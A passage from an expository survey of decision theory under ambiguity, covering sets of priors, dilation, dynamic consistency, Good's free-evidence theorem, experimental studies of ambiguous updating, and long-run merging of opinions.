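Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not think ambiguity is a good reason for a person to bind herself in this way. In Siniscalchi's account of their argument, a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes because an urge is hard to control, but a person can revise her own model of uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that someone who has examined her preferences and still holds them need not be embarrassed by them, and that the critics are expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency. His reply defends consistent planning as coherent, but the official still loses 0.25 by the standard she applied before the study.

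Siniscalchi also has doubts about letting past choices affect present ones, because a person who receives the same information in two decision problems may perceive different amounts of ambiguity. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that existing theories don't show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but argues that choices aimed at robustness can legitimately depend on context.

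### Consistent rules for statistical decisions

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) finds similar problems in rules that use no priors. One such rule, minimax regret, minimizes the largest expected shortfall from the best available choice. The paper discusses the economist Jörg Stoye's example of a trial in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover on one treatment and 99 of 100 recover on another. For each treatment, the rule subtracts half the number of patients from the number of recoveries. This gives 50 for the first and 49 for the second, so the rule selects the treatment with the 55% recovery rate over the one with 99%.

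Few doctors would follow this plan once they saw the data. Lim and Park show that any prior that supports the rule as a worst case must put the difference between the recovery rates at about 2.3 percentage points, regardless of the data. The trial's estimate is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The example is extreme because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigned each patient to a treatment, and a fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients this way. But in simulations with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park find a non-negligible chance that the rule rejects a treatment that a conventional test would favor, particularly when recovery rates are close to 0% or 100%.

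Their remedy applies consistent planning to statistics. The decision maker states one probability distribution for the data and, for each possible result, the set of beliefs she will use if it occurs. She evaluates a plan by averaging its worst cases across the results. One version of the method measures payoffs and another measures regret, and both are dynamically consistent because the best plan contains the best worst-case choice after each result. The sets of beliefs don't have to come from Bayes' rule, so a researcher could use a confidence region instead.

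If the official used her full Bayesian posteriors in this method, she would plan to approve only after a good report and would keep to that plan. But she would value unconditional approval at 0.5, the same as after she made her set rectangular, so the method would bring back the belief she had rejected. She would also need a single probability for each result, and in Ellsberg's urn the report "not yellow" doesn't have one.

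## Whether dilation discredits sets of priors

Keeping to a plan has drawbacks for someone with a set of priors. Someone with a single prior who uses Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility doesn't face them and never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence. Some philosophers therefore argue that a perfectly rational person would have a single prior even when her evidence is poor. One of their best-known examples of the problems with sets of priors is a case of dilation.

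### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White published the example in 2010. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, retells it in roughly these steps:

1. Jack knows whether some proposition A is true. Anna knows nothing about A, so her probabilities for it range from 0 to 1.
2. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin so that Anna can't tell heads from tails. On the heads side he writes "A" if A is true and "not A" if A is false. He writes the opposite on the tails side.
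3. He tosses the coin. Until Anna sees it land, her probability of heads is exactly 1/2.
4. The coin lands with "A" facing up. Anna now knows that it landed heads if A is true and tails if A is false, so heads and A must have the same probability.
5. If she still knows nothing about A, heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If she keeps heads at 1/2, then A must now be at 1/2 too.
6. If "not A" had faced up, she would have had the same problem with heads and "not A".

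Neither outcome looks right. Anna knows the coin is fair and can't tell what the label implies about it, so it seems odd for the label to leave her with no idea how the coin landed. It would be just as odd if a coin toss told her how likely A is. White's solution relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that a person has no reason to distinguish. A then has a probability of 1/2 from the start, and seeing the label changes neither that probability nor the probability of heads.

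Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of heads dilates, by the same mathematics as in the earlier example of an event that matches a fair coin. Under a prior p, heads has probability p(A) if "A" faces up and 1 − p(A) if "not A" does. Anna allows any value of p(A), so the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 in both cases.

Most single priors don't treat the label as irrelevant either. Someone who gives A a probability of 90% raises their probability of heads to 90% after seeing "A" and lowers it to 10% after seeing "not A". The label leaves the probability of heads unchanged only if A starts at 1/2, and the principle of indifference doesn't always give 1/2. Suppose A says that a ball is red, and Anna knows only that the ball is red, blue or green. She could start from 1/2 by treating "red" and "not red" alike, or from 1/3 by treating the three colors alike, in which case the label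 changes her probability of heads.

### Evidence of unknown bearing

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of priors, replied that the label is highly relevant to the coin even though Anna can't tell whether it favors heads or tails. Suppose A is a sentence in a language she can't read. A bystander who can read it and knows whether it is true learns how the coin landed from the same label Anna sees.

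The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reply with the example of a group whose members each have a single prior and disagree about A. They all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss, but they disagree about heads once they see the label. The group's range has dilated, although no one has reasoned badly. If one person can be torn between opinions as a group can, her range can dilate just as reasonably.

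White also argued that dilation violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that a person's present beliefs should match what she expects to believe once she knows more. Anna knows that her probabilities for heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever label she sees, so the principle seems to require that range now, even though she knows the coin is fair.

Defenders answer that her beliefs after "A" and after "not A" are different sets of priors that happen to give heads the same range. The prior that gives A a 90% probability gives heads a 90% probability after one label and 10% after the other, which averages to 50%. Every other prior in the set likewise satisfies Reflection. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account can still lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection, so a defender needs a compelling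 reason to reject the principle. Molinari rejects the version of Reflection that compares ranges and proposes two weaker versions, under which someone who updates every prior still treats her better-informed self as an expert.

### Different kinds of independence

Pedersen and Wheeler think both sides of this debate have confused different notions of independence. Two events are stochastically independent if, under every prior, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. One event is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning whether it occurred leaves the other's lower and upper probabilities unchanged. These notions are equivalent with a single prior, but with a set of priors, one event can be epistemically irrelevant to another even though the two are not stochastically independent.

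They illustrate the difference with a fat coin that lands heads 30% of the time, tails 30% and on its edge 40%. An announcer reports heads as "black" and tails as "white". When the coin lands on its edge, he picks a color for reasons nobody knows. Whatever he says about one toss, the probability that he says "black" about another is between 30% and 70%. The first report is therefore epistemically irrelevant to the second, but he may still be making one depend on the other.

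Dilation is impossible when events are stochastically independent, so a critic can't claim that Anna's label is independent of the coin in that sense and also dilates the probability of heads. This is a good answer to anyone who says that sets of priors let completely unrelated events affect each other, but it doesn't show that Anna should keep the probability of heads at 1/2.

Pedersen and Wheeler do describe a model in which the first coin's probability of heads stays at 1/2. They replace A with the toss of a second coin of unknown bias, and someone announces whether the two coins match. If the second coin lands heads with probability β, then after a match the first coin has probability β of being heads. Their model sets this probability to 1/2 anyway. Given that the tosses are independent, that is correct only if the second coin is also fair. They present the model mainly to show that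 sets of priors can express White's intuition, and less as the right account of the case.

They also consider a game that the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested. After each match, a player guesses how the fair coin landed, winning €1 if she is right and losing €1 if she is wrong. If she tosses another fair coin to choose her guess, she breaks even on average whatever β is. If she uses any other strategy, an opponent who knows it can set β so that she loses on average. For example, if she always guesses heads and he sets β to 0.2, she loses an average of €0.60 per match. Someone who believed that heads had a probability of 1/2 after a match would consider always guessing heads as good as randomizing. The game therefore gives her a reason to randomize her guesses, but not to believe that heads still has a probability of 1/2.

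### Elga's two bets

Another argument for single priors doesn't involve dilation or any evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who cares only about money and will receive two offers in quick succession. She knows about both offers in advance, and her opinion of H (say, that it will rain tomorrow) won't change between them.

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
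|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga argues that no perfectly rational person would refuse both. Someone with a single prior never refuses both, because bet A is favorable if the probability of H is below 60% and bet B is favorable if it is above 40%. But suppose someone has a set of priors whose probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Many decision rules for sets of priors allow her to refuse each bet, and so to refuse both.

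Elga considers several ways she could avoid this. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then she would value a $100 ticket on H at $45, and if her evidence can justify a price that precise, it is hard to see why it can't justify a precise probability. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she has done, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to take bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga objects that once she has refused bet A, bet B offers her exactly what it would have if she had never heard of bet A, so refusing it must be permissible in both cases or in neither.

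One response is to deny that refusing both bets is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both without recommending it. Isaac Levi had already accepted such consequences because he thought people need not use the same prior for every choice. Elga doesn't find this plausible, but says he has no further argument against it.

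The argument does not apply to maxmin expected utility. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that a maxmin decision maker who looks ahead will take both bets. If she has taken bet A, adding bet B guarantees her $5, so she will take it. If she has refused bet A, bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, so she will refuse it too. Her choice about bet A is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes it. But Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

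### Why free evidence can't hurt someone with a single prior

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Evidence is free if looking at it takes no money, time or effort and doesn't change what the outcomes are worth to her. Learning the end of a novel she plans to read doesn't qualify, because it could make reading the novel worth less to her.

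To prove it, let a* be the option with the highest expected utility if she doesn't look. If she looks and sees result E, she will choose the best option given E, which is at least as good as a*:

max EU(a | E) ≥ EU(a* | E).

Multiply both sides by p(E) and add up over all the possible results:

Σ p(E) · max EU(a | E) ≥ Σ p(E) · EU(a* | E) = EU(a*).

The left side is what she expects if she looks, and the right side is what she expects if she doesn't. Looking is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another option better than a*.

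Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles. Urn X holds eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y holds two black and eight white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing the urn, a person expects to gain 1 from the bet. If she can learn which urn it is before betting, she will bet on urn X, for an expected gain of 2.2, and decline on urn Y, for an average of 1.1. Looking is therefore worth 0.1 to her in advance, even though she may get the bad news that it is urn Y.

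### Paying to avoid evidence

Now suppose she knows only that the two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them. Urn X could have from zero to ten black marbles, and urn Y has the rest. Before she knows which urn the coin selected, black has a probability of exactly 1/2, and the bet is worth 1 under every prior. Once she knows the urn, the probability of black dilates to the range from 0 to 1.

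| | Without learning the urn | After learning the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of black | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Expected value of the bet | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Maxmin choice | Bet | Don't bet |

A maxmin decision maker can foresee that she won't bet if she learns which urn it is, so her payoff would be 0. If she doesn't learn this, she will take the bet, which is worth 1. She will therefore pay any price below 1 to avoid learning it.

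The first line of Good's proof still holds for her, because after either result the worst case of her choice is at least as good as that of the bet (0 against −1). The equality at the end of the proof fails. The bet's worst-case values after the two results average −1, but its worst-case value beforehand is 1. If she learns that it is urn X, the worst prior puts no black marbles in urn X, and if she learns that it is urn Y, the worst prior puts none in urn Y. Both can't be true, because the two urns hold ten black marbles between them.

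A rectangular set would restore the equality by adding a prior on which neither urn has any black marbles, although she knows that at least one does. The bet's worst case would then be −1 from the start, so she would decline it whether or not she learned the urn, and she would have no reason to pay.

If she could bind herself to a plan, she wouldn't need to pay either. With free evidence, she can still choose any plan she could have chosen without it, by doing the same thing whatever the result, so her best worst case can't be lower than before. Free evidence hurts her only because she predicts she won't stick to the plan of betting whatever the result.

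This also limits the defenders' answer about Reflection. Anna's sets of priors after "A" and after "not A" are different, but a bet on heads has the same worst case under both, so its maxmin value is the same. Before the toss, she would pay 0.49 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. After either label, the ticket's worst case is 0, so she would sell it for 0.10 and lose 0.39 for certain. Full Bayesian updating alone doesn't force this loss, because under Walley's theory she could decline to sell, whereas under maxmin she takes the 0.10. If she looks ahead, she can avoid the loss by not buying the ticket.

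### Ignoring the evidence, paying, or changing the rule

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having a set of priors is not irrational, and every plausible decision rule for sets of priors permits such payments.

The simplest remedy is to look and then ignore the result. In the urn example, this means betting whatever the result, which is worth 1 under every prior. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a similar 2004 proposal by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, which uses a second-order principle to decide whether updating a particular belief on particular evidence is worthwhile. Pedersen and Wheeler object that it is unclear how to interpret second-order probabilities. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) also adds a higher level of beliefs, partly to deal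 with dilation.

Ignoring evidence conflicts with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that a person should base her beliefs on everything she knows. Good thought his theorem supported this principle, but Bradley and Steele point out that the theorem is about seeking evidence, not using evidence one already has. Ignoring evidence also carries a practical risk. The selected urn's name is no help by itself, but if the decision maker later learns how many black marbles each urn holds, she will want to know which urn was selected, because she should bet only if it holds at least three. A sensible version of this remedy would therefore have her remember the evidence and disregard it only for the decision at hand.

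Another remedy is to accept that a rational person may sometimes pay to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele cite a 2008 paper by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld for the finding that people with sets of priors may do this. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how the money could be well spent, since anyone can ignore unhelpful evidence for free. But the maxmin decision maker in the urn example can't count on ignoring it. If the price is 0.5, paying and then betting is worth 0.5 under every prior, while learning and then declining the bet is worth 0. Given how she will behave, paying is better under every prior. If she is making a mistake, it is declining the bet later or failing to commit herself to it.

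Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule and keep full Bayesian updating. Their rule, a sequential version of what Molinari calls maximality, permits any option unless some alternative is better under every prior. Under this rule, the decision maker may either bet or decline after she learns the urn. They prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule for sets of priors can do better. In Molinari's example with the painted coin, a bet wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Maximality permits Anna to look at the label first, but also to pay a small amount not to look.

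| Rule | Elga's two bets | Learning which urn it is |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | Takes at least one | Never pays to avoid it |
| Maxmin, looking ahead | Takes both | Pays up to 1 to avoid it |
| Maximality | May refuse both | May pay to avoid it, but doesn't have to |

Maxmin passes Elga's test but fails Good's. Maximality fails neither outright, but it permits behavior that critics of both kinds consider irrational. Maximality also gives less guidance than maxmin. If a technology's probability of danger ranges from 5% to 30% and the precaution threshold is 15%, maximality permits both releasing the technology and holding it back.

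### What would settle the disagreement

When the choice is repeated, whether Anna should ignore the label depends on when Jack offers the bet. Suppose he offers her the $100 bet after every toss. The coin is fair, so it lands heads half the time however he picks his propositions, and she gains an average of $5 per toss by always accepting. But if he picks only false propositions and offers the bet only when "A" faces up, the coin has landed tails every time he offers it, and she loses $90 on every bet. If Anna doesn't know how Jack decides when to offer the bet, she has a good reason to let the label widen her range.

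Simulations could show how much a player loses in practice by following each rule. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a simulation that compares a standard Bayesian player with players who use nine different decision rules for imprecise probabilities. Each test consists of 1,000 games, with coins that land heads 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time, and the players learn from the tosses as they play. This is a fair way to compare average winnings, but a maxmin decision maker would also want to know how each rule does on its worst coin. The simulation also wouldn't help Anna decide what to do about a single toss with a label she can't interpret, because she has no series of similar tosses to learn from.

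When someone makes a decision only once, the dispute is about which worst case should count. Before Anna sees the label, a plan to accept the bet regardless of the label has an expected gain of $5 under every prior. After she sees it, the same bet has a worst case of −$90. A critic of sets of priors has to show that she should be able to avoid this conflict even when nothing she knows supports one probability for A over another. A defender of maxmin has to explain why she should act on the −$90 when she knew before the toss that she would face it regardless of the label.

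## How people revise ambiguous beliefs in experiments

A maxmin decision maker who updates every prior will sometimes value a bet less after learning something about it, whatever she learns, and may pay not to learn. Several experiments test whether people behave this way. Most of the participants were students playing for small or imaginary prizes. The results can't settle which rule is rational, since a rule that most people break could still be the right one.

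### Ellsberg's urn after a report

In *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000) compared full Bayesian updating with maximum likelihood updating, using Ellsberg's urn. First, 106 economics undergraduates made Ellsberg's two choices. They then learned that the ball drawn wasn't yellow, and chose again between red and black (blue in the experiment). Full Bayesian updating predicts that they would bet on red, and maximum likelihood updating that they would bet on black. The prize of 1,000 French francs was hypothetical.

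The rules make different predictions only for people with more than one prior, and 76 of the students had earlier made choices suggesting that they had more than one. Of these students, 42 (55%) bet on red, 22 (29%) bet on black, and 12 (16%) were indifferent or couldn't decide.

This is evidence against maximum likelihood updating as a description of most people, but it's weaker evidence for full Bayesian updating. Nearly all of these students had preferred red before the report, so they would still have bet on red if they had ignored it. They would also have bet on red if they had kept to their original plan, because neither bet paid anything on yellow.

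### A message that may be false

In *Ambiguous information and dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) designed an experiment in which ignoring the evidence and updating every prior lead to different choices. Subjects put a price on a bet that paid $20 if a ball drawn from an urn matched a color they chose. The urn held 50 balls of each of two colors. In another round, with a new urn of the same kind, the computer drew the ball and displayed a message about its color before they chose a color. The computer also drew a chip from a bag of 100 chips, in two colors and unknown proportions, and the chip's color determined whether the message was true.

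Suppose a subject thinks the message has a 20% to 80% chance of being true. Each color has a probability of exactly 50% before the message and 20% to 80% after it, whatever the message is. If she is a maxmin decision maker and cares only about expected winnings, her price falls from $10 to $4. If she is ambiguity-seeking and judges a bet by its best case, her price rises to $16. Maximum likelihood updating and Cheng's and Kovach's compromises predict the same changes because, as in Tang's example of the coin toss and the message, they discard no priors here.

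Shishkin and Ortoleva's 2019 draft reports results for 89 Princeton undergraduates, after excluding two who repeatedly gave nonsensical answers. The researchers classified subjects by comparing each subject's price for a bet on the 50/50 urn with the price for a bet on an urn of unknown composition.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Lowered their price | No change | Raised their price | Median change |
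|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% | $0 |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% | $0 |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% | +$1 |

Most ambiguity-averse subjects didn't lower their price, contrary to the prediction. However, 31% did, compared with only 3% of neutral subjects. This gap may partly support dilation, though some of it could be noise. Someone who accidentally overstated her first price for the 50/50 urn would look ambiguity-averse and would also seem to lower her price after the message. Someone who accidentally understated it would look ambiguity-seeking and seem to raise her price, so the increases among ambiguity-seeking subjects could also be partly noise.

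The researchers also measured how much subjects would give up to see the message or to avoid it. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued the message at zero, and 37% gave it a negative value, as dilation predicts. But 43% of ambiguity-neutral subjects also gave it a negative value, which dilation can't explain. Most ambiguity-seeking subjects valued the message at zero, although they should have been willing to pay for it.

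Keeping to a plan made in advance would explain the changes in price. Before the message, a subject can plan to bet on the same color whatever the message is, which gives her a 50% chance of winning under every prior. An ambiguity-averse subject prefers this plan and has no reason to change her price. A subject can also plan to bet on whichever color is in the message, which gives her a 20% to 80% chance of winning, depending on the prior. An ambiguity-seeking subject prefers this second plan for its best case, so her price rises. But Shishkin and Ortoleva cite two other experiments, by Dominiak and co-authors and by Bleichrodt and co-authors, in which people's choices fit dynamic consistency (keeping to the plan) less well than the principle that only what can still happen should matter.

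Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people ignore a message when it would only hurt them and use it when it might help. Their subjects did respond to some messages. When the composition of the payoff urn was unknown, 34% of ambiguity-averse subjects raised their price after the message and 59% of ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs. Tang's rule, which keeps the probability of each color at 1/2 after the message, fits the ambiguity-averse majority, but under it ambiguity-seeking subjects have no reason to raise their price.

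### Draws from an unknown urn

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, also looked for dilation and found no direct evidence of it. They asked 66 Japanese students to value a bet on a draw from an urn of 40 balls in an unknown mix of two colors. The students then valued a bet on another draw, imagining that someone had already drawn a ball of one color or the other and put it back. The researchers modeled the two draws with a contaminated set of priors, which predicts that an ambiguity-averse person will value the bet less after either color. Instead, the more ambiguity-averse a student seemed, the more her valuation tended to rise.

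Noise could produce this result too. A student who accidentally undervalued the original bet would look ambiguity-averse, and her next answer would look like an increase. The prediction is also doubtful. If a person's priors differ only about what the urn contains, drawing a blue ball makes another blue ball at least as likely under every prior, so the draw can't cause dilation. Wada and Kato suspect that many students expected the colors of the two draws to be related. Among the 30 who gave the same value after either color, 60% answered consistently with the theory, compared with 25% of the other 36.

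In a follow-up, the researchers twice drew real balls in front of the students. The range of values again showed no sign of dilation, although more students said they felt confused after the second draw than after the first. Baillon and co-authors have also used share offerings, instead of urns, to study how attitudes to ambiguity change as information accumulates.

### Messages that people do react to

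In other experiments, ambiguous messages did change behavior. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) describes one by Kops and Pasichnichenko, who offered people two similar options along with a message of the kind that causes dilation. The message affected only the option that paid slightly more in every case. People preferred the other option, and when they could choose, they preferred not to receive the message.

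In Kellner and colleagues' experiment, the computer picked a number between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and subjects earned more the closer they guessed. One message meant the number was below 50. The upper half was divided at a known point, and two other messages each meant one of its parts, but a draw from an urn of unknown composition determined which message meant which part.

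Suppose the dividing point is 90. After either of these messages, a subject knows that the number is between 50 and 90 or between 90 and 100, but not how likely each is. A person who considers both colors of ball equally likely should guess 75. A maxmin decision maker who updates every prior should guess about 82, where her expected error is the same under both meanings. Maximum likelihood updating leads to a guess of 70, because the message was more probable if it stood for the wider interval. Someone who planned ahead would guess 75 after either message, because her expected error then doesn't depend on the contents of the urn.

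Kellner and colleagues found that the unknown urn shifted guesses in the direction that full Bayesian updating predicts. They concentrated on subjects who had shown they could apply Bayes' rule to ordinary messages. Among those who were also ambiguity-averse, a significant share of the shift came from hedging between the two meanings. A similar share came from anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a guess. Ambiguity-neutral subjects didn't seem to hedge, which suggests that the hedging was a response to ambiguity.

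### Signals of unknown accuracy

A signal can be clearly favorable even when nobody knows how strong it is. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, studied this case with an urn of ten balls, either nine red and one black or one red and nine black, with equal probability. Each subject picked a color to bet on and stated the known chance of winning the same prize that they would value equally.

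She then answered again for each color of ball that someone might draw from a "signal urn", which had the same contents as the original urn plus equal numbers of extra red and black balls. Adding more balls made the signal weaker. The control group's signal urn had five extra balls of each color. The other group's had either none or 45 of each, and subjects didn't know how likely each case was.

| Extra balls of each color | Chance of winning after a matching ball | After a ball of the other color | Average |
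|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 45 | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| 0 or 45, worst case | 53% | 18% | 36% |

The average stays at 50% when the number of extra balls is known. When it is unknown, a maxmin decision maker treats a matching ball as weak evidence and a ball of the other color as strong evidence, so her average falls. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same result here because each color is drawn with probability 1/2 however many balls there are. A matching ball still raises the worst case from 50% to 53%, so this isn't dilation.

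Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analyzed the answers of 129, excluding those who switched back and forth or reacted to the signals in the wrong direction. They compared each subject's average after the two signals with her starting value.

| Average after the signals | Known accuracy (60 subjects) | Unknown accuracy (69 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the starting value | 20% | 32% |
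| Within 2.5 points of it | 50% | 32% |
| Above it | 30% | 36% |

Not knowing how accurate the signal was therefore made people less likely to update as Bayes' rule requires. But half of the control group, who faced no ambiguity about the signal, also departed from the rule. In the group that didn't know the accuracy, averages above the starting value were at least as common as averages below it.

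The reactions to a ball of the other color are particularly hard to reconcile with maxmin. If the two versions of the signal urn are equally likely, the probability of winning after such a ball is 32%. A maxmin decision maker who takes the stronger version seriously should give a lower value, but 64 of the 69 subjects gave clearly higher ones. Most also reacted too weakly to a matching ball. They behaved as if the signal was probably the less informative one, whichever color it showed. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, Liang found that people react too weakly to uncertain information, especially good news.

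### When a signal contradicts an earlier belief

In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) had subjects take turns predicting the value of a good. The second subject saw the first subject's prediction and stated a belief, then received a private signal and stated another. Subjects weighted the signal as Bayes' rule requires if it confirmed their earlier belief, but overweighted it if it contradicted that belief.

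An earlier version of the paper, *Updating ambiguous beliefs in a social learning experiment*, attributes this to doubts about whether the first person was rational. Suppose the good's value is equally likely to be high or low, and the first person predicted "high". The prediction is 70% accurate under one prior and uninformative under another. A subject who initially trusts the prediction gives "high" a probability of 70%. Her own signal is also 70% accurate.

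If the signal agrees, its probability was 58% under the trusting prior and 50% under the other. Under maximum likelihood updating, she therefore keeps the trusting prior and raises her probability of "high" to 84%, as Bayes' rule requires. If the signal disagrees, its probability was only 42% under the trusting prior, so she discards that prior and lowers "high" to 30%. Bayes' rule applied to her first belief would give 50%.

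The journal version concludes that a generalization of maximum likelihood updating can explain the asymmetry, but full Bayesian updating and related rules can't. However, the ambiguity is part of the explanation; the researchers didn't create it with an unknown urn. Someone might also overweight contradictory signals simply because she trusts her own information more than another person's.

### Why the results conflict

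None of the three main approaches predicts all of these results for ambiguity-averse people.

| Experiment | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood | Keeping to the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn, after "not yellow" | Red | Black | Red | 55% red, 29% black |
| 50/50 urn, after a message that may be false | Lower price | Lower price | Same price | 57% same, 31% lower |
| Hidden number, divided at 90 | 82 | 70 | 75 | Shift toward the full Bayesian answer |

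The experiments differ in how useful the message was. Kellner and colleagues' subjects always learned from the messages whether the number was above 50, so they had a good reason to use them. Shishkin and Ortoleva's message was no help to an ambiguity-averse person. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore only messages that have no value to them in advance. This would reconcile the two experiments, but it doesn't explain why Kops and Pasichnichenko's subjects gave up money to avoid a message they could have ignored.

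The way the question was asked may explain that difference. Shishkin and Ortoleva's subjects priced each bet separately, while Kops and Pasichnichenko's subjects chose between two options. Aversion to unknown odds may be stronger when people compare options side by side, as in the experiments on Ellsberg's original choices. Using the same message and bets for both tasks would test this explanation.

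The evidence for discarding priors also comes from a different kind of situation. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was "not yellow", which rules out some of the balls but gives little reason to distrust anyone, and most people didn't choose as if they had discarded priors. De Filippis and colleagues found behavior that fits discarding when a private signal contradicted another person's prediction, which is a reason to doubt that person. People may therefore use different rules for different kinds of evidence. If so, no experiment with a single kind of evidence could identify one rule that describes them in general.

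## Whether ambiguity disappears as evidence accumulates

The subjects in these experiments saw only one or two pieces of evidence before choosing. Someone who can keep collecting evidence may hope that her range of probabilities will eventually shrink to a single number, even if it widens along the way. Several theorems support this hope, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold.

### Theorems about agreement in the long run

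In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors can expect to agree eventually if they keep sharing evidence. Stewart and Nielsen state the result exactly in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. It assumes that the evidence becomes ever more detailed, until it would settle every question the two people have opinions about. It also assumes that the first person gives probability 0 to every event that the second gives probability 0. The first person is then certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to 0, which is called merging of opinions.

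Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem in 1990 to a set of finitely many priors and all their mixtures, provided that they all agree about which events have probability 0. After any evidence, each updated mixture is a mixture of the original priors' posteriors. No two posteriors in the set can therefore be further apart than the two original priors' posteriors that disagree most, so the whole set converges as the original priors' posteriors do.

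Massimo Marinacci's 2002 result concerns repeated draws, with replacement, from a single urn of unknown composition. Marinacci and Massari (2019) restate and generalize it in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*. If every prior gives the true composition at least some fixed probability, such as 10%, then every posterior concentrates on that composition. The best-case and worst-case values of a bet on the next draw then converge, so the ambiguity disappears.

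### A range that narrows

Suppose an engineer is testing a pump that fails on some fixed but unknown share of its starts. She uses beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown share. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes each such prior by two numbers: γ, the initial probability of a failure, and λ, which determines how slowly that probability changes. After s failures in n starts, the probability that the next start fails is

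(γλ + s) / (λ + n).

The prior therefore has the same weight as λ earlier starts. If λ is 10, γ runs from 10% to 90%, and the pump fails 30% of the time, the range narrows as follows.

| Starts | Failures | Range for the next start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10%–90% | 80 points |
| 10 | 3 | 20%–60% | 40 points |
| 90 | 27 | 28%–36% | 8 points |
| 990 | 297 | 29.8%–30.6% | 0.8 points |

The gap is 8 / (10 + n) however often the pump fails, so the engineer knows in advance how much her range will narrow, but not where it will end up. If she will approve the pump only when the upper probability of failure is 15% or less, 50 starts without a failure are enough. If 10% of starts fail, she needs 150 starts. If 30% fail, more testing will remove the ambiguity, but she won't approve the pump because the upper probability will stay above 15%.

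### When the priors disagree about what is possible

Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair. Another thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 70% of the time. Both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible, but only the second thinks the share of heads could settle at 70%. If it does, the second person's probability of heads rises from 60% toward 70% while the first person's stays at 50%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points toward 20.

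The first person expects them to agree eventually, because she is sure the coin is fair. The second gives lasting disagreement a probability of 50%. Nielsen and Stewart prove a general version of this result in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. If the second of two people can update on any evidence the first might receive, the first must be certain that they will either approach agreement or polarize.

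They also point out that the requirement has little to do with how close two opinions are. Probabilities of 1% and 99% for an event are compatible with merging, but 0 and one in a million are not. People can't always avoid assigning probability 0, because when there are uncountably many possibilities, as with endless sequences of tosses, every prior must assign it to some of them.

The theorem shows that people with certain priors expect to agree eventually, but it doesn't guarantee that they will or specify how long agreement will take. Stewart and Nielsen note that the priors in their coin-matching example of dilation can satisfy the conditions for merging, so a range may widen after the next observation and still disappear in the end.

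### When every model is wrong

Marinacci and Massari ask what happens if the true process is not among those the decision maker considers. In their main example, she believes that someone is drawing balls, with replacement, from one urn in which either 1/3 or 2/3 of the balls are white. One of her priors gives the two compositions equal probability, and the other gives the urn with 2/3 white balls a probability of 75%.

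| How the balls are really chosen | What happens to her range for white |
|---|---|
| From an urn that is 2/3 white | Shrinks to 67%, which is correct |
| From an urn that is 3/5 white | Shrinks to 67%, which is wrong |
| White, white, red, repeated forever | Shrinks to 67%, though a simple pattern predicts every ball |
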